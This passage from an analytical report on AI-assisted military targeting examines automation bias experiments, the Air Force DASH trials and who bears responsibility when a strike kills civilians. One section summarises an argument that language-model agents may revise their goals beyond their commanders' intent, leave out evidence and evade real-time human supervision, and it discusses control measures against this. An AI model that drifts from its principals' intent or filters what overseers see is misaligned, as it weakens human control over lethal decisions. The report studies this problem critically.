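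Several interviewees doubted that the existing system would work at all for autonomous weapons, because it depends on investigators being able to trace each decision to a person. Whether the law can still hold someone liable is a separate question from who should have made the decision, but if tasks were clearly divided, investigators would at least know whom to ask.

### When an AI agent does the interpreting

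All of this assumes that an intelligence analyst interprets the evidence. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, argues that AI agents built on language models may leave the analyst with nothing important to decide. Her 2026 paper, *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, is mainly concerned with agents that combine data from many sensors or help manage a battle.

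In one of the paper's examples, a drone detects four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted message contains a fuel request for a different number of trucks. With older software, programmers would have to specify in advance how to handle such a mismatch. An agent can decide for itself that the mismatch is significant, send another drone to look, and choose whether to involve a human. It can also break a commander's order into smaller goals, reprioritize them as events unfold, and use its memory of earlier missions.

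Davidovic argues that the abilities that make such agents attractive also displace people. Much of the explanation for why a force struck one truck and spared another lies in what the agent looked for and what it left out. The commander's approval still helps cause the strike, but no longer explains much about it.

Davidovic argues that when a commander sees only what an agent has selected, that selection can explain a mistake even though the commander makes the final decision. Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor who relies on a police officer for evidence. The officer says that a suspect was near the scene of a murder and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the officer's selection of evidence explains the mistake.

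Davidovic also argues that testing the agent beforehand would not be enough, because an agent that keeps revising its goals can end up too far from anything its developers or commander intended. A person could not supervise it in real time either, because there is too much activity to follow. Another AI system would have to monitor it, and the human would then be judging whether the agents seemed to be working properly rather than whether there are patients in the clinic.

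The best reply is that the damage depends on what the force lets an agent decide. An intelligence analyst could still be responsible for the evidence if the agent had to attach the original reports, list what it discarded and leave conflicts like the one over the trucks for a person to resolve. Ordinary code, rather than the language model, could determine when the agent must stop and ask. Davidovic also recommends keeping parts of the controlling software outside the language model's control, but warns against relying on human judgement where it can't be effective. These limits would reduce the speed that makes agents attractive. An analyst could check the discarded reports for only a few targets at a time, which is a reason to handle fewer targets when a launcher is beside a clinic.

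## Do people in these roles catch the machine's mistakes?

An intelligence analyst who receives the original reports behind a recommendation may still not read them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by confirming that an irrigation rig is a launcher because the software put a box around it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, an operator might watch an ambulance pull up beside the target and do nothing because the display still shows the attack as approved. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than their own judgement.

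### What weakens a check

More reliable software can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has confirmed 200 correct labels in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

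Time pressure and workload also weaken checking. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that asking a person to make a decision without enough time or information is asking the impossible. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Workload can defeat a check even when no single decision is urgent, for example, if an analyst has 300 files to get through in an hour.

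The effects of losing practice take longer to appear. Staff who no longer match weapons to targets by hand may gradually become worse at spotting a bad match.

Each role probably has a different weak point. Workload affects the intelligence analyst most, since a person has to check every detection. In Gaza, one officer reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name. The operations analyst risks losing practice as software takes over drafting options. The commander usually sees conclusions without the evidence behind them, and so has few ways to resist automation bias. The operator has the least time and is the most likely to make errors of omission. These are inferences from the work each role involves, because the experiments described below did not compare the roles.

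### Friendly or enemy aircraft?

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults from the general public, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. (Michael Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who presented the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons.) Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they saw only part of the aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

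In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and its advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could keep their first answer or change it.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 per cent for those with the least background, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are overconfident in it, and that they learn its limits as they find out more.

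The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the size of the sample suggests. Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a higher rate of switching could mean more bias or more sensible use of advice. Participants also got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing, so many of them had good reason to want help.

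In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, where one of the three researchers works. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they analyzed good and bad advice separately, and they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could confirm the answer by comparing the picture with a guide.

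The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, against 9.0 per cent for the civilians. In only the rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told in the instructions that the adviser was well tested as when told it was still in testing. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

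Kahn and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that cadets follow bad AI advice less often than civilians, but it can't show how often cadets reject good advice. The researchers report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would be a serious problem, but the figure probably includes many rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. It counts a rejection whenever the advice was correct and the participant did not change their answer. The researchers say they included only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of nine conditions, should produce about 524 rounds with advice, and the published count is 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them.

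Cadets are also not yet officers. Kahn and colleagues suggest future experiments with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the military, and mid- or late-career officers. They cite surveys by Paul Lushenko, which found that some groups of military respondents trust AI in theory but have conservative views on how it should be used and overseen. These surveys of opinion do not show whether an officer would notice a mislabelled clinic.

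### Random advice about whom to kill

People did much worse in an experiment that gave them no way to check. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission twice, first in a laboratory with 135 people and then online with 423. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians, for about two-thirds of a second apiece. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried.

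A robot then gave its own opinion. Participants, who had been reminded that mistakes could kill children, judged the image again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could be wrong, but they did not know it agreed or disagreed at random.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First judgements that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Judgements reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
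| Final judgements that were correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Judgements repeated when the robot agreed | 99% | 98% |

Participants who repeated their first answer after the robot agreed with it also became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, even though the robot agreed purely by chance. If an analyst reacts the same way, a commander who asks how sure the analyst is will hear a figure inflated by the software's agreement.

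The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, participants reversed 68 per cent of their judgements when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65 per cent when a plain machine with a text box did. Military software without a face or voice could therefore have a similar effect.

Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real targeting, and they recommend testing people with military experience. Their participants could check the robot's opinion only against their memory of a briefly shown image, whereas the West Point cadets had a guide. The two studies also differed in their participants and measures, but the contrast suggests that people resist bad advice much better when they can look something up. An intelligence analyst with the original imagery is in roughly the cadets' position, while a commander who sees only a label and a percentage is closer to Holbrook's participants.

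### When the advice is about values

An ethical decision model also gives advice that has no answer key. Van der Waa and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, studied how people might share such decisions with software. Seven Dutch health professionals assigned simulated patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home during a pandemic, with too few beds and with patients getting worse while they waited. The participants first worked alone and then tried three arrangements:

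- *Decision support.* The software advised, and the person made every decision.
- *Task allocation.* The software kept the routine patients and passed the moral dilemmas to the person, who could change this division.
- *Supervised autonomy.* The software made every decision, using values it had taken from the person's answers to a questionnaire, while the person watched.

Three of the seven liked decision support best, and two more would have combined it with task allocation. They felt in control with decision support, but many took conflicting advice from the software as a sign that they should change their decision. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the advice came from the choices of ten people with no medical expertise.

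The software offered explanations that might have helped, but the participants were too rushed to read them. With task allocation, they trusted the software with the patients it had kept, and two said that reviewing its reasons took too long. Similarly, if targeting staff use software to sort routine targets from difficult ones, nobody may check the "routine" ones again. The study shows how someone can feel in control while checking very little, but a medical simulation with seven people can't show how common these reactions are.

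A more recent study of military cadets, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), suggests the same. In it, 62 US cadets spent three months of a course working with an assistant on tasks such as validating targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21. The cadets then faced a war dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. Saving the soldiers meant fewer deaths overall.

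After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The rate was almost the same whether the assistant was a robot (49 per cent) or a human (48 per cent). The assistant then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Of the 30, 16 returned to their original answer and 14 settled on a new one.

None of the advice contained new facts. No group answered twice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds only because they were asked again, and a changed mind on a moral question isn't necessarily a mistake. But a commander's decision should not depend on which recommendation appeared last. Tossell and colleagues suggest showing the competing values at the same time. For the launcher beside the clinic, that would mean showing the danger to patients and to troops together before recommending anything.

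### Speed and quality in the Air Force's DASH experiments

The tests closest to real staff work are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which battle managers and software companies work on simulated problems for about two weeks. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that an officer who led the first sprint, in April 2025, said machine support improved both the speed and the quality of decisions. The next two sprints produced figures.

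| | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to targets | Draft whole courses of action |
| Time, people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time, software | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Quality, people | No percentage published | 48% of options viable |
| Quality, software | "On par" with people; one tool 70% valid | 97% viable for the best tool |

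The gain in speed is large and consistent. Decisions were also faster in 2026 tests, according to Host (2026) in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* and Henley (2026), who covered a sprint with a mixed Air Force and Space Force crew.

The quality of the software's recommendations is less certain. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the DASH 2 software was as accurate as people, and that one adjustment would have raised a tool's valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind the sprints, was more cautious, telling The War Zone for *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that not all the options were viable. For example, the software might propose a weapon with an infrared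 sensor without accounting for cloud. An experienced weaponeer would probably notice that mistake, but might never see the option.

The number of options the software produces makes it doubtful that analysts would catch its mistakes. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An operations analyst who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to check one company's output. In practice, the software would have to select a few to show, and the analyst would never see the rest.

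The DASH 3 result looks much better for the software, but the Air Force judged which options were viable and tactically valid. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the 97 per cent figure only for the best tool and compares it with a typical result for people. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, listed other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal training, gave them about 20 pages to absorb beforehand, and deliberately put them under pressure. Some participants were fairly junior, and the data were unclassified approximations of what they normally use. The company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the briefing so that its software could process them. Ohlund said none of the six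 companies' tools was ready for operational use.

These caveats reduce the gap between people and software but may not remove it. The experiments also left out how many bad machine options the operators caught, the most important number for a commander. Researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance and workload in DASH 2, but neither official account gives a catch rate. Henley reports that operators came to trust the software more as DASH 3 went on, and one lieutenant called some of its outputs "80% solutions" and a good foundation. Whether that trust was justified depends on whether the staff could find and fix the other 20 per cent. People who produced viable plans only 48 per cent of the time might also struggle to recognise a bad plan in the same unfamiliar setting, although criticising a plan is often easier than writing one.

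### Why a second reviewer may add little

The obvious safeguard is to have two people check each recommendation. Suppose that the software makes 100 mistakes and that each reviewer, working alone, would miss 20 of them. If the two miss mistakes independently of each other, the second will miss a fifth of the 20 that the first let through:

100 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 4 mistakes missed by both

Now suppose that both reviewers look at the same screen. Fifteen of the 100 mistakes come from an outdated map, and nothing on the screen reveals them, so both reviewers miss all 15. Each also overlooks 5 of the other 85 through inattention. Each reviewer still misses 20 in total, exactly as before, but the number that gets past both is now:

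15 + 85 × (5/85) × (5/85) ≈ 15.3

The second reviewer reduces the missed mistakes from 20 to about 15, instead of to 4. A third reviewer at the same screen would add almost nothing. The second reviewer would be far more useful checking a different source, such as a recent photograph or someone who knows the district. Records like those for the school building in Minab need this kind of check.

The second reviewer should also work without knowing the software's or the first reviewer's conclusion. In Holbrook's experiments, people almost never changed their judgement when the robot's matched it. Approval from a reviewer who has already seen a conclusion is therefore weak evidence that the conclusion is right.

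Sources can also be wrong together without any AI. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes how radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported enemy movement on a ridge, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and the shots wounded two Rangers. The three sources looked separate, but the intercepts may have led everyone to expect an enemy on that ridge, in which case the three reports were not independent.

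### The mistakes people make without software

Ramos concludes that machines should inform decisions to kill in close combat but not make them. His case supports the first claim better than the second, since he thinks software that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Holbrook and colleagues note that official reports acknowledge hundreds of civilian deaths in US drone attacks, while independent estimates reach the low thousands. They presume that most of these deaths were unintended and partly due to human biases. A fair test of AI advice has to compare it with this record rather than with a staff that never makes mistakes.

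People can also reject a machine that is right. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew shot it down. The War Zone describes a DARPA test in which a fighter pilot, convinced that an AI assistant would endanger him, switched it off before it could help. The Air Force also worries about such distrust. Tucker (2026) reported in September, in *Will airmen trust AI?*, that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents would take new doctrine, training and permissions.

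A reviewer can therefore do harm as well as good. Suppose software recommends 100 attacks, of which 5 would hit civilians by mistake. A reviewer stops 4 of those 5 but also wrongly stops 6 of the other 95. Total mistakes rise from 5 to 7, so an accuracy score would make the reviewer look useless. But the reviewer has prevented four attacks on civilians by giving up six valid targets, which most commanders should accept unless those targets pose an immediate danger. If the software had instead recommended holding fire and the reviewer had wrongly overruled it six times, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did once, the reviewer's mistakes would have killed people. A force should therefore record mistaken attacks and mistaken decisions to hold fire separately rather than rely on one accuracy figure.

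### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

*Judging before seeing the advice* is sensible but not enough. Participants in the aircraft, drone and war-dilemma experiments gave a first answer before receiving advice, and many still abandoned it. None of those experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so they don't measure how much the order helped. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study of meal planning in which techniques that made people think harder reduced overtrust in AI. They suggest a compulsory pause before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. In their own laboratory experiment, people who stuck to their judgement had started out more confident (66 out of 100) than those who gave in (49), so an analyst also needs enough evidence to be confident in a first judgement. Recording that judgement also lets the force see how often the software changes people's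 minds and whether it does so for the better.

Evidence is mixed on whether showing a machine's uncertainty helps people catch its mistakes. A short statement about testing made a difference to the West Point cadets but hardly any to the matched civilians. The robot's general warning that it could be wrong did not stop Holbrook's participants from following it, and the Dutch health professionals had no time for longer explanations. A warning probably works best if it is brief, concerns the case in hand and shows the person what to check. For example, "Map last updated in 2013" gives an analyst something to check, unlike "82 per cent confident".

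A force could mix false recommendations into an analyst's queue and count how many the analyst catches. Airport security uses a similar method, projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. None of the experiments described here tested this method on targeting staff. However, people check less carefully when an aid is always accurate, which suggests that planted errors could help keep analysts alert. They would also give commanders the catch rate, which DASH did not publish. Finding 40 of 50 planted errors, for example, would give a catch rate of 80 per cent, give or take about 11 points. The software must remove every planted error before it can reach a weapon, so starting in exercises would be safer. The force should also check whether analysts start rejecting more good recommendations.

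*Limiting decisions per hour* also lacks a direct test. The case for it rests on the Dutch participants who skipped the explanations, and on Horowitz and Kahn's finding that people changed their answers slightly more often in harder rounds, which had less time and more hidden features. A limit may be less of a burden than its opponents fear. If a proper check takes four minutes, the 340 or so targets a day that US forces struck in Iran would need about 23 hours of analysts' time, or three people on eight-hour shifts. That excludes proposed targets that the staff rejected, which could multiply the work. But at that pace, the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would need about 67 analysts working at once, more than three times the size of the 20-person cell.

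*Training.* Military education may help to explain why the cadets did better, as Kahn and colleagues think. But they did not assign anyone to be trained, and young people who choose West Point differ from other students in many ways. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians. Knowledge of AI is not an obvious explanation, because participants' AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for attending West Point. Practice in identifying things and making decisions under pressure may matter more than lessons on how algorithms work. If Horowitz and Kahn are right that a little knowledge is dangerous, a short introduction to AI could even make staff trust it more.

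Training also has to include work without the software. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports an experiment in which people classified images with help from a biased AI and then continued alone. They went on making the AI's errors at about the same rate, and the bias spread to ambiguous images. They seem to have learned a wrong rule from the software, which is slightly different from losing a skill. Intelligence analysts face a similar danger. If they learned from the software what a launcher looks like, switching it off for a day will not restore their independent judgment. The practice cases should have answers that someone established without the software, and analysts should see those answers afterwards.

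## Who is answerable when a shared decision goes wrong?

If every check fails and the strike on the launcher kills patients in the clinic beside it, an investigator has to ask who caused the deaths, who is morally to blame and who is legally liable. These may be different people. Software that ranked the strike first helped to cause the deaths, but nobody can blame or punish software. An analyst who made an honest mistake may have helped to cause the deaths without deserving much blame. A senior commander may be liable for poor supervision despite taking no part in the attack.

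The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) similarly distinguishes causal, moral and institutional responsibility. Only people can have moral responsibility, though even a volcano can have causal responsibility. Institutional responsibility, which includes legal responsibility, comes with a person's job. In some forces the commander alone might be institutionally responsible for a drone strike, although the analysts who studied the video and the operator who fired share the moral responsibility.

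### What the law requires

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable for crimes their subordinates commit. According to *Command Responsibility*, a 2021 article by US Army lawyer Matthew Miller, commanders are liable if they knew or should have known about the situation and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent, report and punish violations. The main treaty provisions are Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, and Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court.

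The "should have known" standard is important for a staff that works through software. Commanders at every level must look for information reasonably available to them, and they can't rely on assurances they had reason to doubt.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who "plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions and to refrain from disproportionate attacks. Those people include the commander and, on a natural reading, the operations analyst who prepares the options. It is less clear that an intelligence analyst who labels a building is planning an attack. The article does not specify who must cancel or suspend an attack when the facts change, so that duty can fall on an operator who sees an ambulance arrive. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it supports many of its provisions.

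A breach of Article 57 is not automatically a crime, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and ordinary carelessness is not enough. Under command responsibility, a commander can answer for a subordinate's crime only if a subordinate committed one. If an analyst was merely careless, or a weapon misidentified its target, there may be no such crime, however poor the commander's supervision was. Matthew Miller suggests that a commander who failed to prevent a weapon's wrongful attack could be criminally liable, but that seems doubtful unless some person also committed a crime.

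Other kinds of liability are easier to establish. Armed forces can punish carelessness through military discipline. Under Article 91 of the protocol, a state that breaks the rules may have to pay compensation, whichever member of its forces was at fault.

### Three failures at the clinic

These cases are invented. They use the scores from the earlier launcher example, in which the lowest total is best.

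*The intelligence analyst mislabels the clinic.* The software uses a four-year-old map and labels the building a disused storehouse. The analyst confirms the label without opening a patrol report in the same file, written last month, that mentions a clinic. The estimate of civilian harm from a strike therefore falls from 0.6 to 0.1. With the first officer's weights, striking now scores 0.18 against 0.30 for waiting, and the commander approves the strike.

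The analyst did not know about the clinic but should have, because the report was in the file. That failure could justify discipline, though probably not a war-crimes charge. If the analyst had four minutes for the file, skipping the report was careless. If the analyst had only 20 seconds, the officer who set that pace should have known that reports would go unread and probably deserves more of the blame. The commander did not know about the clinic either, but if the screen showed the map's date, the commander had a reason to ask for something newer.

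A record of the 0.18 would help the commander because it is good evidence that the staff had predicted little civilian harm, but it would not prove that the commander was right to rely on the prediction. To judge that, an investigator would need to know which sources the analyst had opened and which parts of them the commander could see. The number of other files that arrived in the same hour would help show whether the analyst had a fair chance of finding the report.

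*The operations analyst omits a safer option.* This time everyone knows about the clinic. The second officer, whose troops are under the rockets, is in command. Striking now scores 0.29 and waiting scores 0.43, so the commander strikes. The unit also had a smaller weapon ready, which would have scored 0.21 and reduced civilian harm from 0.6 to 0.2. The operations analyst left it out of the options because the unit seldom used it.

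Matthew Miller explains that if several weapons would achieve the military aim proportionately, the attacker must choose the one that poses the least risk to civilians. The operations analyst, whose job is to know the weapons, should have known that the smaller one was available. Unless a practical obstacle prevented its use, leaving it out was a failure to take a feasible precaution. The commander may not have thought of the smaller weapon, but could have asked what else the unit had.

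Anyone who reads the scores would think the commander behaved well by choosing the better of the two options. An investigator would discover the omission only by comparing the options with a list of the weapons that were ready at the time. If software had drafted the options and dropped the smaller weapon, the operations analyst might never have seen that option. The investigator would then have to find out who configured the software and whether anyone had told the analyst what it filtered out.

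*The commander overrides the model's recommendation.* The first officer is in command again. Waiting has the lower score (0.30, against 0.43 for striking now), so the model recommends waiting, but the commander orders the strike. Command responsibility hardly matters here because the commander made the decision personally, and Article 57 applies directly.

The commander knew about the model's warning, but that warning is not a legal finding. The 0.43 combines danger to patients, danger to troops and doubt about the target, so a lawful strike can have a bad score. The commander may have just heard by radio, for example, that the launcher was about to fire on a crowded barracks, which nobody had entered in the model. The 0.6 estimate for civilian harm is stronger evidence than the total because it indicates how much harm the commander expected. To convict under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor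 would still have to prove the commander knew that the harm would be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. A reason the commander wrote down before the launch would be more useful to the court than either number.

The operator may also share the blame. In the policy note *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, Seumas Miller (2025) argues that operators freely choose to fire and ought not to if the attack would be unlawful. An operator had little reason to refuse if the screen showed only that the commander had approved the strike, but had more reason if they could see the estimate of harm and the patients.

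A force could easily misuse these records by questioning only the commanders who overruled the model. Commanders would then learn to follow it even when they have good reasons not to. In the first two cases, the commander followed the model's recommendation and patients still died. Investigators should therefore examine a sample of the attacks that the model recommended, as well as those it warned against.

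### Could nobody be responsible?

In each of those cases, somebody made a questionable decision. But a loitering munition out of radio contact could kill civilians even if everyone had done their job properly. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem a responsibility gap in 2004. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, quote his concern about the "injustice of holding men responsible" for machines they could not sufficiently control.

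Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Its premise is that we can fairly blame people only for what they could foresee and control. The programmer could not foresee what a learning weapon would do in a particular valley. The commander chose the area, but could not predict or control which vehicle the weapon would attack. The weapon selected the vehicle, but it can't deserve blame or suffer punishment. So it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible, even though the killing was wrongful.

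Seumas Miller replies that people can know a weapon is unpredictable. If commanders or politicians knew this, or should have known it, and deployed the weapon anyway, they are morally responsible for the unjust harm that results. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. In his April 2025 policy note, Miller wrote that there is no moral responsibility gap, even if there is a legal one. In his October article, he qualified this claim with "arguably".

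Miller also argues that people can be jointly responsible for one killing. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, a drone crew studies the video, their commander gives the order and the operator fires. They each act toward a shared end, which is to kill the man only if he really is laying a bomb. Each is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the death. On this view, adding people to the staff does not in itself reduce each person's responsibility.

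This is a good answer to a commander who deploys a poorly understood weapon and then pleads surprise. It is less complete for a rare failure of a well-tested one. Every weapon sometimes fails, and a commander who uses one that misidentifies a vehicle once in a thousand attacks is not necessarily to blame. Blame depends on whether the risk was worth taking and whether the limits were tight enough. Miller mentions the size of the warhead, the distance to civilians and whether the weapon can learn during its mission. A commander could therefore be responsible for taking the risk without deserving blame for the death, as can happen with an ordinary bomb.

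The idea of a shared end also seems to fit a four-person drone crew better than a large staff. An analyst who confirms hundreds of labels a day may not know which of them will lead to attacks. Miller's suggestion that armed forces give each role specific duties in advance helps here, because they can then hold people to account for failing in those duties. For example, if a force makes the operations analyst responsible for listing every suitable weapon, it is clear who should have listed the smaller one.

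Matthew Miller argues that a weapon's failure can be truly unforeseeable only the first time. He says the commander must then report it and have it investigated, and may be criminally liable for continuing to use the weapon without doing so. This seems right if the same fault recurs, but people may disagree about whether it is the same fault. If a weapon mistakes an irrigation rig for a launcher in June and a crane for a launcher in July, that could be two separate surprises or one known inability to tell launchers from other long machines. A software update could also introduce new mistakes.

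Matthew Miller acknowledges that investigators must be able to find out why the software acted as it did. Otherwise, commanders would probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. Investigators also need to know which attacks involved the software, but a US military spokesperson has said there was no way of knowing this for specific strikes.

### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes the nearest person takes the blame, whether or not they deserve it, so there is no gap in responsibility. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator of an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

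Walker-Munro and Assaad describe two accidents that seem relevant, though neither involved a weapon. In 1981 a hydraulic robot arm killed Kenji Urada while he was doing maintenance on it, and in 2022 a chess robot broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. In both cases, they write, the victim got the blame for violating the safety protocol. They also imagine a pilot who attacks a convoy carrying refugees because the drones accompanying the pilot's aircraft have classified it as military. The pilot is the easiest person to blame, even if there was no way to check the drones' assessment from the cockpit.

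In a targeting staff, the analyst, instead of the operator, could be blamed for a failure they had little control over. When the analyst confirms that the clinic is a storehouse, the software logs a name and a time. There may be no record of who decided to keep using a four-year-old map or to allow only 20 seconds per file. Better logs of analysts' clicks could therefore make scapegoating easier, unless the force also records who made the decisions about maps, software and workload. After the strike on the school in Minab, officials blamed human error, which could mean a careless analyst or an agency that never updated its maps.

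Sometimes, however, the operator is at fault. If an operator saw the ambulance, had a working radio link and had time to stop the attack, failing to stop it was a serious mistake. Seumas Miller holds supervisors of an autonomous weapon responsible only if they could override it in practice, and his example includes a built-in delay before firing. Giving the operator half a second to press a stop button would not meet that condition.

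### How much does the human change the outcome?

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose measuring a person's causal contribution by how uncertain the outcome remains once we know the machine's output. If an analyst always does what the software recommends, no uncertainty remains and the analyst's contribution is 0. If the outcome is unrelated to the software's output, the analyst's contribution is 1.

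The model measures uncertainty as entropy, written H. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Let Y be the machine's classification of a vehicle and Z the outcome, attack or no attack. Then:

human share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before we know the machine's classification, and H(Z | Y) is what remains afterwards. The model assigns all of the remaining uncertainty to the human.

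Suppose that the software classifies half of all vehicles as targets, and that the analyst follows it 95 times in 100, whichever classification it gives. The two outcomes are then equally likely, so H(Z) is 1. The rest of the calculation is:

H(Z | Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29

human share ≈ 0.29 ÷ 1 = 0.29

An analyst who followed the software 80 times in 100 would have a share of 0.72, and one who followed it 99 times would have a share of 0.08. Douer and Meyer find that the human share is often low even when the human performs major functions. In their example of an autonomous weapon, a person makes the final decision on every attack. They conclude that broad policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading, because that human may still have little effect on the outcome.

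A small causal share does not necessarily mean little blame. The 0.29 is an average over many decisions, but blame for the clinic concerns only one. In that case, the analyst could have prevented the deaths by opening the patrol report, however often the software had been right before. An analyst who approves everything without looking has a share of 0 and is to blame because the job was to look. The share also does not depend on the quality of the decisions. Someone who overrules the software five times at random gets the same 0.29 as someone who catches exactly its five mistakes.

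An investigator of a single event might learn more from an older measure, which Douer and Meyer discuss but reject for their own purpose of designing systems. It sets a person's responsibility at 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before that person's choice would have made a difference. If the commander would have called off the strike on learning about the clinic, N is 0 for the analyst, whose responsibility is 1. If three reviewers decide by majority and all approve, one other vote must change before any one reviewer's vote matters, so N is 1 and each reviewer's responsibility is one half. These add up to more than 1, which fits Seumas Miller's view that people can share responsibility without dividing it up.

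The ResQu figure also depends on which decisions are counted. The analyst in the example sees both vehicles that the software classifies as targets and vehicles that it does not. If the analyst sees only the vehicles it flags, and still approves 95 in 100, the software's output is the same every time. All the variation then comes from the analyst, so the share rises from 0.29 to 1 even though the analyst is no more careful than before.

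Douer and Meyer acknowledge other limits. Their model assumes the human and the machine behave consistently over time, and their worked example assumes a rational person who knows how capable the machine is. It leaves out stress, workload and time pressure. It also considers only one human and one machine, so it can't divide the human share among a commander, two analysts and an operator. The other 0.71 in the example comes from software that people designed, bought and decided to use, and those people may be to blame for how it behaves.

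A force could still use the model before anything goes wrong, which is a much better use than reducing someone's punishment after an attack. If an analyst's share, calculated from the logs of an exercise, is near 0, either the software is very good or the analyst is not really checking it. Planting errors would help the force find out which.

### What happened in Geneva

A new treaty could state more precisely who must do what with an autonomous weapon. States discussed such a treaty in Geneva in November 2026, at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, but they did not agree to negotiate it.

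The chair of an expert group said in a United Nations transcript that the group had spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement and had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. By then, more than 70 states considered the group's work a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was enough to begin negotiations.

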